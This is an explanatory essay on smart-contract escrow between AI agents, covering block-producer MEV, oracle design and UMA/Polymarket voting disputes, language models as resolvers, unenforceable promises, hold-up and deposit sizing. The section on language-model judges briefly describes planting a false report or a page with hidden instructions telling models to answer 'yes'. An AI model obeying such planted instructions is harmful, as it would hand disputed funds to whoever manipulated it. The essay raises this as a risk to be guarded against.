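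This makes little difference for a deal worth 100, because the interventions involved tens of millions of dollars and targeted particular accounts. Nobody will assemble the validators over a badly cleaned dataset, so a cheated client shouldn't expect their help either. The risk is more serious for a contract that holds a very large pool of money, or money that somebody else claims was stolen.

### Block producers with interests of their own

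A transaction often waits in a public queue before it enters a block. The block producer can read the queue, choose which transactions to include and in what order, and add its own. The profit it can make this way is called *maximal extractable value*, or MEV.

Suppose an agent orders florins from an automated exchange that raises its price after each purchase. The price is 100, and the agent has said it will pay up to 105. The block producer can put its own purchase first, which pushes the price to 104, let the agent buy at 104, and then sell its own florins at the higher price. The exchange's contract ran as written, but the agent paid 4 more than it would have without the block producer's purchase.

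The dataset escrow is much less exposed to transaction reordering, because its outcome hardly depends on the order of transactions. It names the provider's account as the one to be paid, so a block producer gains nothing by copying the provider's file. If it paid whoever first sent a matching file, the producer could copy the file from the queue, submit it first and claim the 100 itself.

Block producers can still threaten the provider's payment by leaving out its transaction near the deadline, since the client can reclaim the money after noon on Friday. But the provider needs only one producer to include the transaction. If half the producers were colluding and the network chose each one at random, the chance that they would control ten blocks in a row would be 1 in 1,024. On Ethereum, ten blocks take about two minutes. A provider that submits its file an hour early is fairly safe unless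 somebody bribes nearly all the producers.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on cooperation between AI agents has mostly ignored this problem. It often assumes that a mediator with no interests of its own collects the agents' messages and carries out their agreements. On a blockchain, the block producer has that role, and it can see the other agents' moves, simulate the results and insert the move that earns it the most.

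Two drivers at a crossing illustrate the danger of bribery. A signal picks at random who goes first, and each driver gets 4.3 on average by obeying it. A driver who bribes the signal's operator to go first gets 7, so a bribe of 2 leaves both that driver and the operator better off. Because the signal is supposed to be random, the other driver can't prove from one bad result that anyone cheated.

Some methods for training cooperative agents have the same weakness. They require each agent to know the other's internal parameters. Owners may not want to publish these, so they would ask a mediator to vouch for them, and the mediator could take money to lie. Sun and colleagues also note that in the simulated contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, an agent that proposes a contract can learn to keep nearly all the gains. In a real system, agents would compete to be the proposer, for example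 by stopping their rivals' proposals from reaching the mediator.

In one real case, several traders lost about $20 million in April 2023. A block producer had committed to publish a block that others had assembled, without seeing its contents first. It exploited a fault in the service that delivered the block, read the transactions inside, and published a different block that took the traders' money. It lost part of its deposit for breaking the rules, but that was a tiny fraction of what it gained.

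Sun and colleagues offer examples rather than experiments. Most of the researchers worked for organisations that develop Ethereum or study MEV, so they had reason to find the subject important. Their criticism is convincing for auctions, exchanges and any agreement that gives the mediator a choice, but less convincing for a contract that pays one named account for one specified file.

Some contracts can also hide the information that a block producer would exploit. In a sealed auction, each bidder first publishes only a hash of its bid, then reveals the bid after bidding closes. The block producer can't read the bids before then, so it has nothing to base a fake bid on. Another approach is to assemble blocks inside protected hardware, though the agents then have to trust that hardware. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nearly half of Ethereum's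 blocks already come from systems that use trusted computing.

### What an agent can check before it deposits money

The blockchain stores a contract as machine instructions, which are hard to read. If the developer has published the source code, the agent can compile it and check whether the result matches the stored instructions. Public websites do the same comparison and label matching contracts as *verified*. Verification only establishes that the agent is reading the right code. Of the contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection, 79% had verified source code, and attackers had still exploited all of them.

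The agent can then check the contract for flaws or pay another model to do it. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the best agent found 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench's collection. If a scan finds half of all serious flaws, and one contract in ten has such a flaw, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious flaw only from 10% to about 5%. Years of use while holding large sums are better evidence of safety, because many people have had a reason to attack the contract.

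To rule out an upgrade key, the agent has to check whether the contract passes requests to another address and who can change that address. It has to make the same checks on every other contract involved, including the one that issues the money. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar-backed tokens, can freeze their tokens in any account, so even an escrow with no administrator can end up holding 100 dollars that nobody can move.

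Finally, the provider should know when a deposit counts as permanent. A competing block sometimes replaces the newest block on a chain, and a deposit recorded in the replaced block can disappear. Bitcoin users commonly wait for six blocks, or about an hour, after which a reversal is very unlikely. Ethereum normally declares a block final after about 13 minutes, and validators could then reverse it only by forfeiting at least a third of all the ether they have locked up as collateral. For a job that costs 60 and takes hours, the provider loses little by waiting 13 minutes to start.

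## How does a contract find out what happened outside the blockchain?

Suppose the client wants the cleaned dataset on a hard drive and will pay the 100 once a courier has delivered it. The courier's website shows when the parcel arrives, but the escrow contract can't check it. The computers that run the contract must all reach the same result, and a website can give different answers at different times (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). If each computer checked the website, they could record different owners for the 100.

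A contract can use only data already on the blockchain. For example, somebody has to look up a parcel and send the contract a signed message saying that it arrived. The contract can check the signature but not whether the parcel arrived. A service that supplies such claims is called an *oracle*, and the contract's inability to check them is the *oracle problem*.

The simplest oracle is one company with one signing key. The evaluator in the draft ERC-8183 standard has the same role. Both agents have to trust such an oracle completely. If it lies, or if someone steals its key, the contract pays the wrong agent even though it follows its rules exactly. Other designs reduce this dependence, but the agents still have to trust somebody.

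### Price feeds

If the agents agreed on a price in dollars but the client pays in ether, the contract needs an exchange rate. Chainlink, the dominant oracle network, combines reports from many independent operators. Price feeds of this kind usually publish the median report.

Suppose six of seven operators report prices between $2,000 and $2,003 for one ether, and the seventh reports $9,000. The median stays between $2,000 and $2,003, while the average jumps to about $3,000. Three dishonest operators out of seven can't push the median outside the range of the honest reports, but four can set it to any value.

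A median offers no protection when the market price itself is artificial. An attacker who buys heavily on a small exchange can move the price there, and honest operators who read that exchange will report the manipulated price. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) lists contract weaknesses that make this easier. Some contracts rely on a single source, and some accept any price change, however large. Others let an attacker trigger the update, so the attacker can move the price and have the contract read it in the same block. Kota cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that 41 attacks of this general kind took over $400 million in 2022.

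### Proofs about web pages

The courier's website poses a different problem, because it is the only source and everybody accepts it. The provider can see there that the parcel has arrived, but needs a way to prove this to the contract.

Websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, which assures the provider that the page comes from the courier. But *DECO* (2019) points out that TLS alone doesn't prove to anyone else where the data came from. Both sides hold the same secret keys during the session, so the provider could forge a record saying "delivered" that looks just like a real one. The courier could solve this by signing its pages, but it would have to change its website, and it could refuse to sign for some customers.

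The DECO protocol needs no change to the website. A third party, the verifier, helps set up the connection and keeps a share of the key, so the provider can't forge a reply. The provider gets that share only after committing to the encrypted reply it received. It can then prove a single fact about the page, such as the delivery status, without revealing anything else. The verifier signs that fact for the contract. TLSNotary, an older project, also splits the key with an outside party. Town Crier instead fetches the page inside an enclave, which signs what it received.

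With DECO or TLSNotary, the client has to trust that the provider hasn't bribed the verifier, because together they could forge any page. With Town Crier, the client has to trust the chip's maker. In all three cases the client also has to trust the courier, because the proof will be valid even if a driver marks the wrong parcel as delivered. These methods suit facts that one accepted website states in a fixed form, such as a bank balance or a flight's arrival time. They don't help when someone has to weigh several sources or interpret a rule.

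### Claims that stand unless somebody objects

An *optimistic oracle* accepts a claim from anyone who backs it with a deposit, and treats the claim as true unless somebody objects before a deadline. The best-known one is UMA. Its largest public test has been Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events by buying shares that pay $1 if the bet is right and nothing if it is wrong.

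1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. A first dispute starts a new round with a new proposal. If somebody disputes that one too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's tokens, after a debate of 24 to 48 hours on the chat platform Discord.
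4. The holders vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the holder's tokens. An outcome needs 65% to pass. A proposer who turns out to be wrong, or too early, loses the bond.

UMA now lets only approved addresses propose outcomes for Polymarket markets, though anyone can still dispute them, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). The initial list had 37 addresses, including employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA. The change was meant to stop inexperienced users from proposing outcomes too soon. Premature proposals had been the main problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 past votes and found that 54% had ended in the verdict "too early".

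Most claims go undisputed. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposals on Polymarket and 1,604 disputes, or about 1%. This makes the system fast and cheap, but the lack of a dispute is good evidence that a claim is true only if somebody is checking. A wrong proposal that nobody disputes within two hours becomes final. PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* describes the procedure to explain how a market on a baseball game paid the wrong side.

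How well the bond deters lying depends on the size of the deal. Suppose a false claim would earn the proposer *G*, and the chance that somebody successfully disputes it is *p*. Lying is profitable on average if *G*(1 − *p*) is greater than 750*p*. That requires *p* to be below about 12% for the hard drive, where *G* is 100, but only below about 93% for a contract worth $10,000.

In a deal between two agents, the one that would lose money has a reason to watch, but the client would have to lock up $750 to defend $100. As with the wagers in Schwartzbach's escrow, objecting is profitable only if the judges are unlikely to be wrong. Here, they would have to be wrong less than about 12% of the time, ignoring any share of the liar's bond the client might win. A smaller bond would suit such deals better. A newer UMA contract, which OpenZeppelin audited, allows a different bond and challenge period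 for each request, within a set range.

### Who votes, and what they have at stake

UMA fines voters who end up in the minority. This should encourage honesty, because a voter with no other information about how others will vote can expect them to choose the true answer. But the fine applies even when the majority is wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, explains that a voter who expects a few large holders to back a false answer is therefore safer joining them. It found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass any outcome.

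In March 2025, a prediction market with about $7 million in trading covered whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome. Others challenged the proposal, but a vote upheld it. According to Crypto Valley Journal (2026), one actor cast 25% of the votes.

In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal article (republished by Mint) analysed a year of UMA voting. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, which UMA's rules allow. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

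UMA and Polymarket rejected the criticism. A spokesman for Risk Labs said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote, and that UMA spreads authority instead of giving it to a single decision-maker. In March, Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" and promised improvements.

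The Journal's figures show that many voters had a motive to vote dishonestly, but not how often they did. A dispute counts toward the one in five even if only one small voter had a small bet on it. A voter known as Scout, who admitted betting on disputes he judged, argued that people with no money at stake spend at most five minutes on the evidence. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his voting pool had removed him from its committee over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. But the problem he describes is real, because checking a claim takes work and an oracle that excludes interested voters has to pay someone else to do it.

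### What it costs to buy a verdict

An oracle is safe from a profit-seeking attacker only if corrupting it costs more than all the contracts that depend on it would pay out for the lie. Liu and colleagues turn this into a formula for a single market. Let *W* be the value of the tokens committed to the vote, α the share of them needed to win, and *G* the most an attacker could gain from a false result. The attacker has to control tokens worth α*W*, so the market needs

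*W* ≥ *G*/α.

With a threshold of 65%, a market where a false result is worth $6.5 million needs at least $10 million in committed tokens.

To test UMA, Liu and colleagues estimated *G* as the money still bet on each disputed market. Of the 3,029 markets with usable figures, 24 required tokens worth more than everything UMA's voters had staked, and the other 99% passed.

This test can make an oracle look safer than it is, because it considers one market at a time, while the same tokens decide every dispute. Suppose the voters have committed $10 million, so that $6.5 million controls the result. A market that would pay an attacker $5 million looks safe. But if two such markets come up for a vote together, the attacker can win $10 million with the same $6.5 million. Anyone can also write a new contract that pays out according to an oracle's published answers, so the oracle may not have a record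 of every contract that depends on it.

The attacker still owns the tokens after the vote. UMA fines voters in the minority, so a successful attacker loses only what the tokens fall in price. If it buys tokens for $6.5 million and sells them for 20% less, the attack costs $1.3 million, and one $5 million market is enough to make it profitable. UMA relies on the price falling much further once people lose confidence in the oracle. That may happen, but the size of the fall isn't tied to the attacker's gain, and the fall doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets. *SoK* adds that a lower price makes the next attack cheaper. An attacker may not need to buy tokens either, since it can pay holders for their votes, and one form of bribe costs the briber nothing when it works.

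Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the tokens behind a false verdict and use them to compensate the victims, but wouldn't reverse the payout. An attacker would then lose the whole $6.5 million instead of a fraction of its value. In simulations based on Polymarket's and UMA's records, paying enough voters to take part cost at most about $120 in 99% of the markets with enough stake, assuming that checking the facts costs a voter $1 on average. The figure rises to $480 if checking costs $4. All this assumes that somebody appeals every false verdict and that the reviewer is always right, so the parties still have to trust the reviewer.

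### When the facts are clear and the wording isn't

Enough stake can deter voters from answering falsely, but only if the question has a correct answer. In June 2026, UMA's voters had to settle a dispute even though everyone agreed on what had happened.

Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), which holds a very large amount of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. The Polymarket market "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" had a deadline of 11:59 p.m. New York time that day and more than $60 million in trading. Strategy disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June.

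Traders who had bet on "Yes" argued that the sale took place before the deadline and that the question required nothing more. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), Polymarket published a bulletin telling voters that nothing had confirmed the sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation didn't count. Two proposals of "No" were disputed, so the question went to a vote. Crypto Valley Journal reports that voters could choose "No" if they thought the announcement date mattered, "Yes" if they thought the sale date mattered, or "Too Early" if they found the rules too vague. Markets that were identical except for their deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already paid "Yes" without a dispute.

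The market settled as "No", and traders sued Polymarket over it, according to a July news report that Liu and colleagues cite. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit from the same month alleging that the whole settlement process is open to manipulation. But even honest voters would have had to choose between two reasonable readings of one sentence.

Other large disputes have been similar. One market, with over $200 million in trading, depended on whether a jacket and trousers worn by Ukraine's president counted as a suit. Another, with $345 million, stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

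One more sentence, saying whether the sale or its disclosure had to happen in May, would easily have prevented the Strategy dispute. Two agents writing an escrow should also name the source that counts, the time zone of the deadline, and what happens if the source publishes nothing. Finding such gaps in advance is harder than fixing them. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had led to disputes. The models identified the disputed markets with 40% to 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from how events unfold rather than from visibly bad drafting.

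Polymarket often clarifies its rules after a market opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications, most made after the question was on the blockchain but before anyone had proposed an answer. Whoever can write them has some of a judge's power. Polymarket has also overruled UMA on rare occasions. In 2024, for example, it compensated traders after UMA ruled against them in a dispute over whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency. In the Strategy case, however, Polymarket's contract required it to follow the vote, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

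Other platforms don't use token votes. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has its own staff decide, so traders have to trust the company. On the trading platform Hyperliquid, validators run software that settles each market using a data source named in advance. This keeps token holders with an interest in the outcome out of the decision, but it works only for questions that a data source can answer. A feed with the exact time of Strategy's sale would not have settled whether the sale also had to be disclosed in May.

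### Language models as judges

A language model can read a rule written in ordinary English, search for evidence and give an answer within seconds. UMA has a bot that does this for about half a cent per question. If such answers were reliable, two agents could use a model to judge any deal, even one too small to justify a bond or a vote.

Kota tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Each model received the same evidence, up to ten web pages per question, and had to answer yes or no. Individually, the models agreed with Kalshi's ruling 81% to 82% of the time. Combining their answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised agreement to 83.4%, but the results varied greatly by subject.

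| Type of question | Number | Combined accuracy | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | 30 | 93.3% | 13% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 13% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% | 14% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 12% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 24% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% | 19% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 20% |

Always answering "no" would have been right for 59% of the full set of questions, so the models' answers about companies were of little use. Kota summarises an earlier Chainlink test that found a similar pattern with a single model, which scored 99.7% on sports and about 84% on politics.

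Adding more models helped so little because they made the same mistakes. If three models that are each right 82% of the time made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time, but in the test it was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong too in 77% of cases. Often the errors came from the evidence. One question asked whether a stock index would pass a certain level by the end of 2025. The index had passed it, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no".

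Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy was only 76%, nearly 7 points lower than with a simple vote. He blames persuasive but wrong arguments, though his figures suggest that these explain at most part of the drop. During the debate, 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 changed from wrong to right. Even if each of the 45 had made the final answer to a different question wrong, they would account for less than 4 points.

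Agreement between the models is more useful as a filter. When all three gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split, they were right only 58% of the time. An escrow could accept the confident, unanimous answers and send the rest to a person. Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions he tested it on, so the filter may be less accurate on new ones. The models also had no way to answer "too early", which is how most UMA votes end. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all three and would probably score higher.

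Disputed questions are a harder test. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once, and the models' answers matched the final outcome in 71% to 90% of cases. The final outcome can itself be wrong, as UMA's was on the mineral deal, so a match doesn't prove that the answer was right. The models could also search the web. They were told to ignore anything published after the decision, but nothing else prevented them from using it, so some may have found the result.

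None of these tests included anyone trying to deceive the models. Somebody with money on the outcome could publish a false report, or a page with hidden instructions telling models to answer "yes". Kota names planted evidence as a danger but didn't measure its effect. Because his three models read the same pages, one false report could mislead all of them. If it misled only two, the split would send the question to a person, but if it misled all three, the result would look like a confident, unanimous answer. Deceiving a model might take only one convincing web page, while controlling a UMA vote takes 65% of the tokens. A model acting alone is therefore probably safe only for contracts where a false answer would earn very little.

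## Which promises can a contract not reach?

Even if an oracle immediately supplied the contract with every relevant fact, and all of them were correct, the contract could respond to a broken promise only by moving the assets in its own account and updating its own records, which other systems may consult. How far the contract can enforce a promise therefore depends on what the agent promised.

### Carrying out, permitting and pricing

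A contract can carry out a promise to move assets it already holds, such as paying 100 on delivery. Chan and colleagues mention another example, the assurance contract, in which many agents pledge money to a shared project, which receives it only if the pledges reach a target. Once the money is in the contract, nobody can back out. A promise to pay from an ordinary wallet next month is much weaker, because the client can empty the wallet first.

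A contract can permit or refuse a digital action that needs a key or service under its control. For example, a data centre could accept a computing job only if the contract lists the customer as approved. Because a contract's data is public, another service, perhaps a program in an enclave, has to hold any secret key and follow the contract's records.

For all other promises, a contract can only set a penalty, by taking a deposit that the agent loses if it breaks its word. The agent can still choose to break the promise and lose the deposit.

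| Promise | What the contract can do | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 100 on delivery | Carry it out | Nothing, once the money is locked |
| Deliver a machine part | Price it | Keep the part and lose the deposit |
| Keep a secret | Control access to the file, then price leaks | Pass on what it has read |
| Not train a larger model | Refuse jobs on computers it controls, price the rest | Train on other computers |
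| Not attack a rival | Price it | Attack and lose the deposit |

If the machine part costs 100 and the client's factory loses 5,000 while it waits, a refund covers very little of the damage. A contract could transfer legal title to the part if the ownership records were on the blockchain, but the client would still have to get the part from whoever has it.

A deposit that backs a promise to keep a secret has to stay locked for as long as the secret matters. If the contract returns the deposit after a year, the agent's financial reason to stay silent ends then.

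Promises not to do something are especially hard for a contract to enforce, because it has to block every way of doing it, whereas a provider who promises a dataset needs only one way to deliver it. Chan and colleagues suggest that future agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others promise the same. A contract could block the training run at every data centre that follows its records, but the developer could use one that doesn't. An attack on a rival may not need a data centre or any similar service. The deposit can at least go to the victim, and Chan and colleagues recommend compensation for physical harm that nobody can undo.

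### Terms that nobody wrote

Even when a smart contract fully controls an act, it can apply only the terms that somebody wrote. Sklaroff (2017) argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that smart contracts therefore lack two useful features of ordinary contracts.

A smart contract can't enforce a vague promise, because a program needs precise terms from the start. Written contracts often rely on vague terms. A company that hires a sales agent can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" and lets a court decide what that means if there is a dispute. Precise terms take longer to negotiate and may turn out to be wrong, while vague ones are more expensive to litigate. The parties to a written contract can choose whichever costs less.

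Smart contracts also make it harder to forgive a breach. In Sklaroff's example, a vendor ships poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. With a paper contract, they can agree on this over the phone. With a smart contract, they have to write a new contract, unless they thought to include the option in the first one.

Sklaroff also describes a dispute over an ordinary contract between two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3. R3 agreed to help Ripple find business and to negotiate a longer partnership in good faith. In return, it got an option to buy 5 billion units of XRP, the currency of Ripple's network, for $42.5 million. By September 2017, that much XRP was worth about $1 billion. Ripple sued to cancel the option, alleging that R3 hadn't kept its side of the deal, and R3 sued to enforce the option. Sklaroff argues that a smart contract could never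 have worked for this deal, because nobody can translate "good faith" into code.

He contrasts smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a system from the 1970s that let companies' computers exchange orders and invoices. The system had produced no reported lawsuits in about four decades. One explanation he gives is that managers could still change terms and settle problems informally, and that both sides had invested too much in the relationship to fight over small matters.

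This evidence comes mostly from companies that traded with each other for years. Two agents that meet for a single job have no such goodwill to lose. Some of the other costs are easy to reduce. A contract can let the parties change any term if both sign, and agents can reuse that clause without predicting what will go wrong. Sklaroff objects that adding a way to renegotiate only moves the cost to the drafting stage, but this objection is more convincing for a specific option, such as a 60-day extension, than for a general clause. A party that the contract pays can also give the money back. If the provider delivers an hour late and the contract refunds the client, a satisfied client can still send the 100.

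Automatic execution prevents the other party from refusing to perform, so a client that discovers a fraud can't withhold a payment the contract has already made. Vague terms also remain a problem, because an arbiter still has to apply them.

### Why rigidity can be useful

The power to hold out also makes promises hard to believe. Suppose that, of the provider's 60 in costs, 40 is for writing software that is useful only for this client's unusual file format, and 20 is for running it. The agreed price is 100, payable after delivery. Once the provider has spent the 40, the client says it will pay only 50. The provider would lose 40 by walking away but only 10 by accepting, so it accepts. A provider that expects this won't write the software, even though the job would have benefited both sides.

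Economists call this *hold-up*. An escrow prevents it here if a program can check that the dataset is the right one. Because the 100 is already locked, the provider can ignore the client's announcement, deliver the data and collect the full price.

*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) explains why courts handle hold-up badly. When two parties change a contract halfway through, they may be adapting sensibly to new circumstances, or one may be exploiting money the other has already spent. A court often can't verify the facts it would need to tell which. The paper's classic example is *Alaska Packers v. Domenico* (1902), in which fishermen who had already reached Alaska refused to work without higher pay.

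Economists have designed contracts that resist hold-up. Some specify in advance how any renegotiation will work, including who makes the final offer. Others ask both parties to report what they know, and set payments that make lying expensive. All of these contracts require the parties to be sure that the payments will be made. But courts tend to dislike damages fixed in advance, and the parties may later agree to drop them. Holden and Malani argue that a smart contract can collect the damages without a court. Courts might still object, but Holden and Malani think judges may allow such contracts when sophisticated parties have knowingly committed themselves. Both had done consulting work for a blockchain startup, and Malani advised another blockchain company, though they say neither relationship bears on the question.

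Rigid payment is most useful when combined with good information. *Smart Contracts, IoT Sensors, and Efficiency* (Bakos and Halaburda, 2020) models the two separately, comparing conventional contracts with contracts that use automatic execution, sensors or both. To see why combining them matters, suppose a vaccine shipment is worth 150 if it stays cold and nothing if it gets warm. It costs the seller 60, including 20 for refrigeration, and the price is 100.

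If the escrow can detect only arrival, the seller skips refrigeration and still gets paid, so nobody orders. With a temperature sensor but no escrow, the buyer knows the shipment stayed cold but can still refuse to pay, and it would cost the seller more than 100 to sue. The trade works only if the sensor controls the escrow. In a version of the paper titled *Blockchains, Smart Contracts and Connected Sensors*, Bakos and Halaburda find that the two technologies together enable every efficient trade in their model, including some that neither enables alone. Whether to use both depends on what they cost.

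Automatic execution by itself can be harmful. An earlier version, *When Do Smart Contracts and IoT Improve Efficiency?* (2019), reports that it usually makes more trades possible, because the parties can promise not to hold each other up, but in some cases makes fewer possible.

### When both parties want to drop the contract

Holden and Malani suggest that a blockchain can make a contract impossible to renegotiate, but the parties can still agree to new terms even if the blockchain prevents them from changing the code.

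Suppose the client locks 100 for the cleaned dataset but, before the provider starts work, finds that it no longer needs the data. If the provider does the work anyway, it earns 40 and the client loses the full 100. The client can instead offer the provider 50 to let the deadline pass. The provider then earns 10 more, the client loses 50 less, and the provider doesn't spend 60 on useless work. A second contract can enforce this deal by paying the provider 50 once the first contract has refunded the client. The two parties can therefore change the outcome even though the first contract runs exactly as written.

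This kind of renegotiation answers some of Sklaroff's concerns, and it is harmless unless the promise was meant to protect somebody else. Suppose two AI developers each deposit 1,000 and promise not to train a larger model, with any forfeited deposit going to the other developer. If only one of them trains the model, it loses 1,000. If both do, they exchange deposits and neither loses anything, so the contract does not discourage them from breaking the promise together.

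They could instead agree that the contract will burn forfeited deposits. Each would then lose 1,000 whatever the other did, and a side payment between them couldn't recover it. But this works only if the contract has no clause letting them change the terms when both sign. Such a clause makes an ordinary sale more flexible, but here it would let the developers cancel their promise whenever they both wanted to.

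Penalties that hurt both sides can also invite threats. Under the earlier contract, which burns everything if the two reports on delivery disagree, a client that has received the dataset can threaten to deny it and offer the provider 30 to deny it too. If the provider believes the threat, it takes the 30, because telling the truth would leave it with nothing. Automatic execution helps somewhat, because the contract can burn the money as soon as the second report arrives, whereas parties to a lawsuit can settle for months before a judge imposes a penalty. But the agents can still bargain before they report.

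### A seller that can replace its own contract

All these side deals need both parties to agree. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) instead studies a seller that can replace the contract in every period without the buyer's consent. This assumption is realistic, since according to the paper's 2021 version, 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance systems had administrator keys.

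Suppose the seller offers a permanent licence for a dataset that costs nothing to copy. The buyer values the licence at either 100 or 20, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. A seller that could commit to one price forever would charge 100 and earn 50 on average. Without that commitment, it would cut the price if the buyer refused to pay 100, so the buyer would wait. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a seller able to change its price very often would sell almost immediately at close to the lowest valuation, which here is 20.

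Brzustowski and colleagues show that the seller can do better with a contract in which the buyer reports their valuation without the seller seeing it. With these numbers and very short periods, such a contract could work as follows.

1. If the buyer reports 100, it has an 80% chance of getting the licence immediately for 40. If it reports 20, it has to wait.
2. If there is no immediate sale, the contract sells the licence with the same small probability in each later period, at the value the buyer reported. The average wait is long enough to make a later sale worth only 60% as much to both sides.

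A buyer with a valuation of 100 has no reason to lie. If it tells the truth, it has an 80% chance of gaining 60, which is worth 48. If it reports 20, it eventually gains 80, but the delay reduces the value of that gain to 48. A buyer with a valuation of 20 would lose by reporting 100, because it would have to pay more than it values the licence.

If there is no immediate sale, the seller can infer that the buyer probably has the lower valuation, because the chance of a valuation of 100 has fallen from one in two to one in six. If the seller keeps the contract, it will get 33.3 on average, which is worth 20 after the delay. If it replaces the contract, it loses the buyer's report, and its best option is then to sell immediately for 20. So it gains nothing by replacing the contract, and a slightly shorter wait would make keeping it strictly better.

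At the start, the seller has a 40% chance of selling for 40 and a 60% chance of continuing with a contract worth 20, for an expected value of 28. This is well below the 50 it could earn with full commitment, but more than the 20 that Coase predicted. Brzustowski and colleagues prove that the seller keeps some of this advantage however often it can replace the contract.

The seller keeps its promise because breaking it would destroy valuable information. This works only if the seller can't read the buyer's report, which an ordinary smart contract would reveal. The seller must also be unable to cancel a sale the contract has ordered. Otherwise, it could wait for the contract to offer the licence for 40, infer that the buyer values it at 100, and cancel the sale to charge more.

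## How large a deposit is needed, and what if the agent cannot afford it?

When a contract can only put a price on a broken promise, the price has to be high enough to matter. In the dataset job, the price is 100 and the work costs the provider 60. Suppose the provider also locks up a deposit, *D*, and a spot check catches a bad delivery with probability *p*. A provider that does the work earns 40. A provider that sends junk collects 100 if the check misses it. Otherwise, it gets nothing and forfeits the deposit. Cheating is no better than working if

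(1 − *p*) · 100 − *p* · *D* ≤ 40.

This is the same as *p*(100 + *D*) ≥ 60. A provider that skips the work saves 60 but has a probability *p* of losing both the price and the deposit. The smallest deposit that deters the provider is 60/*p* − 100.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Deposit needed | Cost of locking it up for a year at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 |
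| 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 590 |

At 60%, the risk of losing the price is enough without a deposit. A provider that owns only 200 can post a sufficient deposit if the chance is at least 20%. Below 20%, no deposit it can afford will make its promise credible.

Locked money can't earn anything elsewhere. At 10% a year, locking up a deposit of 500 for a week costs the provider only about 1. But if errors in the data could take a year to surface, the contract has to hold both the price and the deposit for that year, and locking up the deposit alone costs 50, more than the provider's profit. The client can offer a higher price to help cover this, which also reduces the deposit needed, since a provider paid 110 instead of 100 has 10 more to lose. Better checking usually helps more. Raising *p* from 10% to 50% cuts the deposit from 500 to 20.

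The formula assumes that the contract never takes an honest provider's deposit by mistake and that the deposit keeps its value. A deposit in a currency that could lose half its value before the job ends has to start out twice as large.

### Harm larger than the deposit

The provider gains at most the 60 it would have spent on the work by cheating, but it can do far more damage through carelessness than it could gain or pay for. A party that can't pay for the harm it causes is *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party takes too little care and engages in too many risky activities. If it owns $30,000, it treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way.

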